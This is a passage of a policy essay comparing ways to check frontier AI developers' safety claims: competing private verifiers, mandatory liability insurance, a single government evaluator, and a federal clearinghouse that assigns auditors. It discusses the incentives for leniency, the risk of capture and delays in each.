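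Hadfield and Clark recognise that a market with only two or three AI companies could hardly support several verifiers. They also want developers to be able to switch verifiers easily, so that verifiers have to keep improving. But easy switching would let developers leave strict verifiers as well as slow or expensive ones. Requiring developers to declare earlier bad reports, as Europe does for medical devices, would be a sensible compromise.

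Small numbers make supervision easier, though. If five developers each reported every six months, there would be only ten reports a year. Officials would have to redo two of them to match the share of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat, and with enough staff they could redo all ten. FSC's accreditation body, by comparison, inspected 3% of audits. A developer that wanted to leave a strict verifier might also find only one or two others with the necessary skills, and officials would probably ask why it had left.

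### Failures that come too late

Cars fail on the road and bonds default, but an AI safety verifier could do poor work for years without a catastrophe to expose it. If its carelessness left its clients with a combined 1-in-50 chance of a disaster each year, there would still be an 82% chance of no disaster in ten years.

The threat of losing a licence after a disaster is correspondingly weak. If the verifier's business is worth $50 million, a 1-in-50 chance each year of losing it is an expected loss of about $1 million a year, or $100,000 for each of ten reports. METR used four times that amount per report in computing credits on one inquiry. A verifier that cared only about money might well spend less on testing and take the risk.

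Smaller incidents give earlier warning. If a model takes part in a cyberattack on another company soon after a verifier has passed it, officials have a reason to re-examine that verifier's work. They would learn less about how well the verifier tests for other dangers, since it may test well for hacking but badly for biological misuse.

A verifier can also become more lenient without changing its tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test that exposed dangerous behaviour in last year's models may miss it in this year's. A verifier that keeps using the old test saves money, and its reports look as thorough as before. Using the same checklist for years does much less harm in forest auditing.

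### Can the licensor judge the verifier?

Hadfield and Clark's claim that verifiers would not compete on quality holds only where the government can measure quality. Their example of self-driving cars favours the claim because officials can compare the accident rates of each verifier's clients, but there are no such rates for catastrophes that have never happened.

The licensor could instead test the verifiers by giving each one a model with a hidden dangerous flaw and seeing which ones find it, much as undercover reporters once submitted a fake hip implant to Europe's device certifiers. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which officials try to break into systems that a verifier has approved. Such tests would expose careless verifiers before a disaster happened. They work best if the verifiers cannot tell them from ordinary assignments, but disguising them would be difficult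 with so few clients.

AI models are easier to recheck than forests or carbon offsets, because a second examiner can run the same tests on an exact copy. Gujarat's chimneys could also be retested. But repeating the tests would not settle whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which the FRONTIER Act asks IVOs to judge.

All this requires officials who understand frontier models. Hadfield and Clark admit that their system would reduce the government's need for technical experts but not remove it. The licensor would also have few established methods to measure verifiers against. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, even Fathom, the main advocate of the IVO model, describes the field as young and not yet adequate for AI.

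### Insurance in place of verifiers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money. Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover and has a 1-in-50 chance of a full claim each year. The insurer should charge at least $20 million a year. If it ignores the developer's weak safeguards and charges $5 million, it can expect to lose $15 million a year.

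A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI makes a further argument by analogy with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the owner gets nothing for that. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does benefit, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety. Similarly, an insurer that covered most AI developers might fund safety research that no single developer would pay for. But this argument supports one large insurer or a shared pool, not rival insurers that each cover one or two developers.

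Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that some smaller AI companies already buy insurance to win business customers and must adopt the safeguards that insurers demand. But it also says that insurers cannot set such requirements well for frontier AI until someone can model the risks.

Developers would still shop around. They would tend to pick the insurer with the lowest premium, which is often the one that underestimates the risk most, even if every insurer is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp found the same effect in credit ratings. Insurers would soon correct such mistakes if claims were frequent, but one that underprices a risk with a 1-in-50 chance of occurring each year has an even chance of going 34 years without a claim.

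A policy's payout limit weakens the incentive further. If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the policy pays out $1 billion, the insurer bears a thousandth of the harm and has no financial reason to care about the rest. The insurer also pays only for harm for which its client is legally liable. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53, unlike an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, does not focus on making AI companies liable for harm.

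Many insurers may not want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are pulling back because they cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still mostly price that risk instead of reducing it.

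CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, but a frontier developer's insurer could insist on seeing more. The insurer would then need experts to test the model, and might hire a verifier to do it. This may be the most useful part of the idea, because the insurer would be choosing the verifier and would lose money if the verifier missed something.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme, which would avoid both shopping for leniency and the shortage of cover. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based mainly on the effective computing power it used. But if the fee depended only on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of the same size. To charge them differently, the government would have to judge their safeguards itself.

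### A single government evaluator

If a public body did all the testing, developers could not choose their examiner. Bova and colleagues compared such a body with their market of verifiers, assuming that it caught unsafe companies as well as the careful verifiers did. The public body prevented more unsafe conduct because it never became careless to save money.

Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, because the public body also slowed companies down when the risks were low. Private verifiers stop investing where they cannot deter unsafe conduct, which limits the damage when regulation isn't worth having. But the basic model assumes that a disaster makes the company lose its prize and harms nobody else, which is a poor assumption for catastrophic risks. Under that assumption, a 50% chance of disaster is worth taking if skipping safety makes development four times as fast. When they add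 large enough harm to outsiders, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. For the dangers that the FRONTIER Act covers, their model may therefore support a public evaluator more strongly than they suggest.

AI companies might try to capture a public evaluator, for instance by offering its staff jobs. Bova and colleagues think it would be harder to win over many private verifiers than one agency. This is true if a company has to satisfy most of them, but a company that can choose its verifier needs to win over only one.

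Delay is a stronger objection to having a single evaluator. Every model would wait in the same queue, and Europe's experience with medical devices shows how fast a queue can grow after rules tighten. Officials would then have to choose between holding up safe models and letting some through unchecked. OpenAI's blueprint lets models through when CAISI misses its deadline. A sole evaluator would also apply the same methods to every developer, so a danger that its tests missed would go unnoticed everywhere.

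Political pressure may be the greatest risk. A new administration could replace the evaluator's leaders and change how it judges every developer at once. It might also care more about keeping American companies ahead of China's than about strict tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Private evaluators face political attacks too. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

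The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, help pay them from an industry fee and assign them to developers. There would still be several verifiers, but developers could no longer choose their own. However, the fee is optional, so a developer that dislikes assigned auditors could stay out. Congress could prevent this by making the scheme compulsory for the largest developers.

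A clearinghouse would still need someone to check the auditors' work, and a small public evaluator could do that. Repeating two or three of ten yearly assessments would take far fewer staff than doing all ten, and a backlog of these checks would not delay any developer's release.
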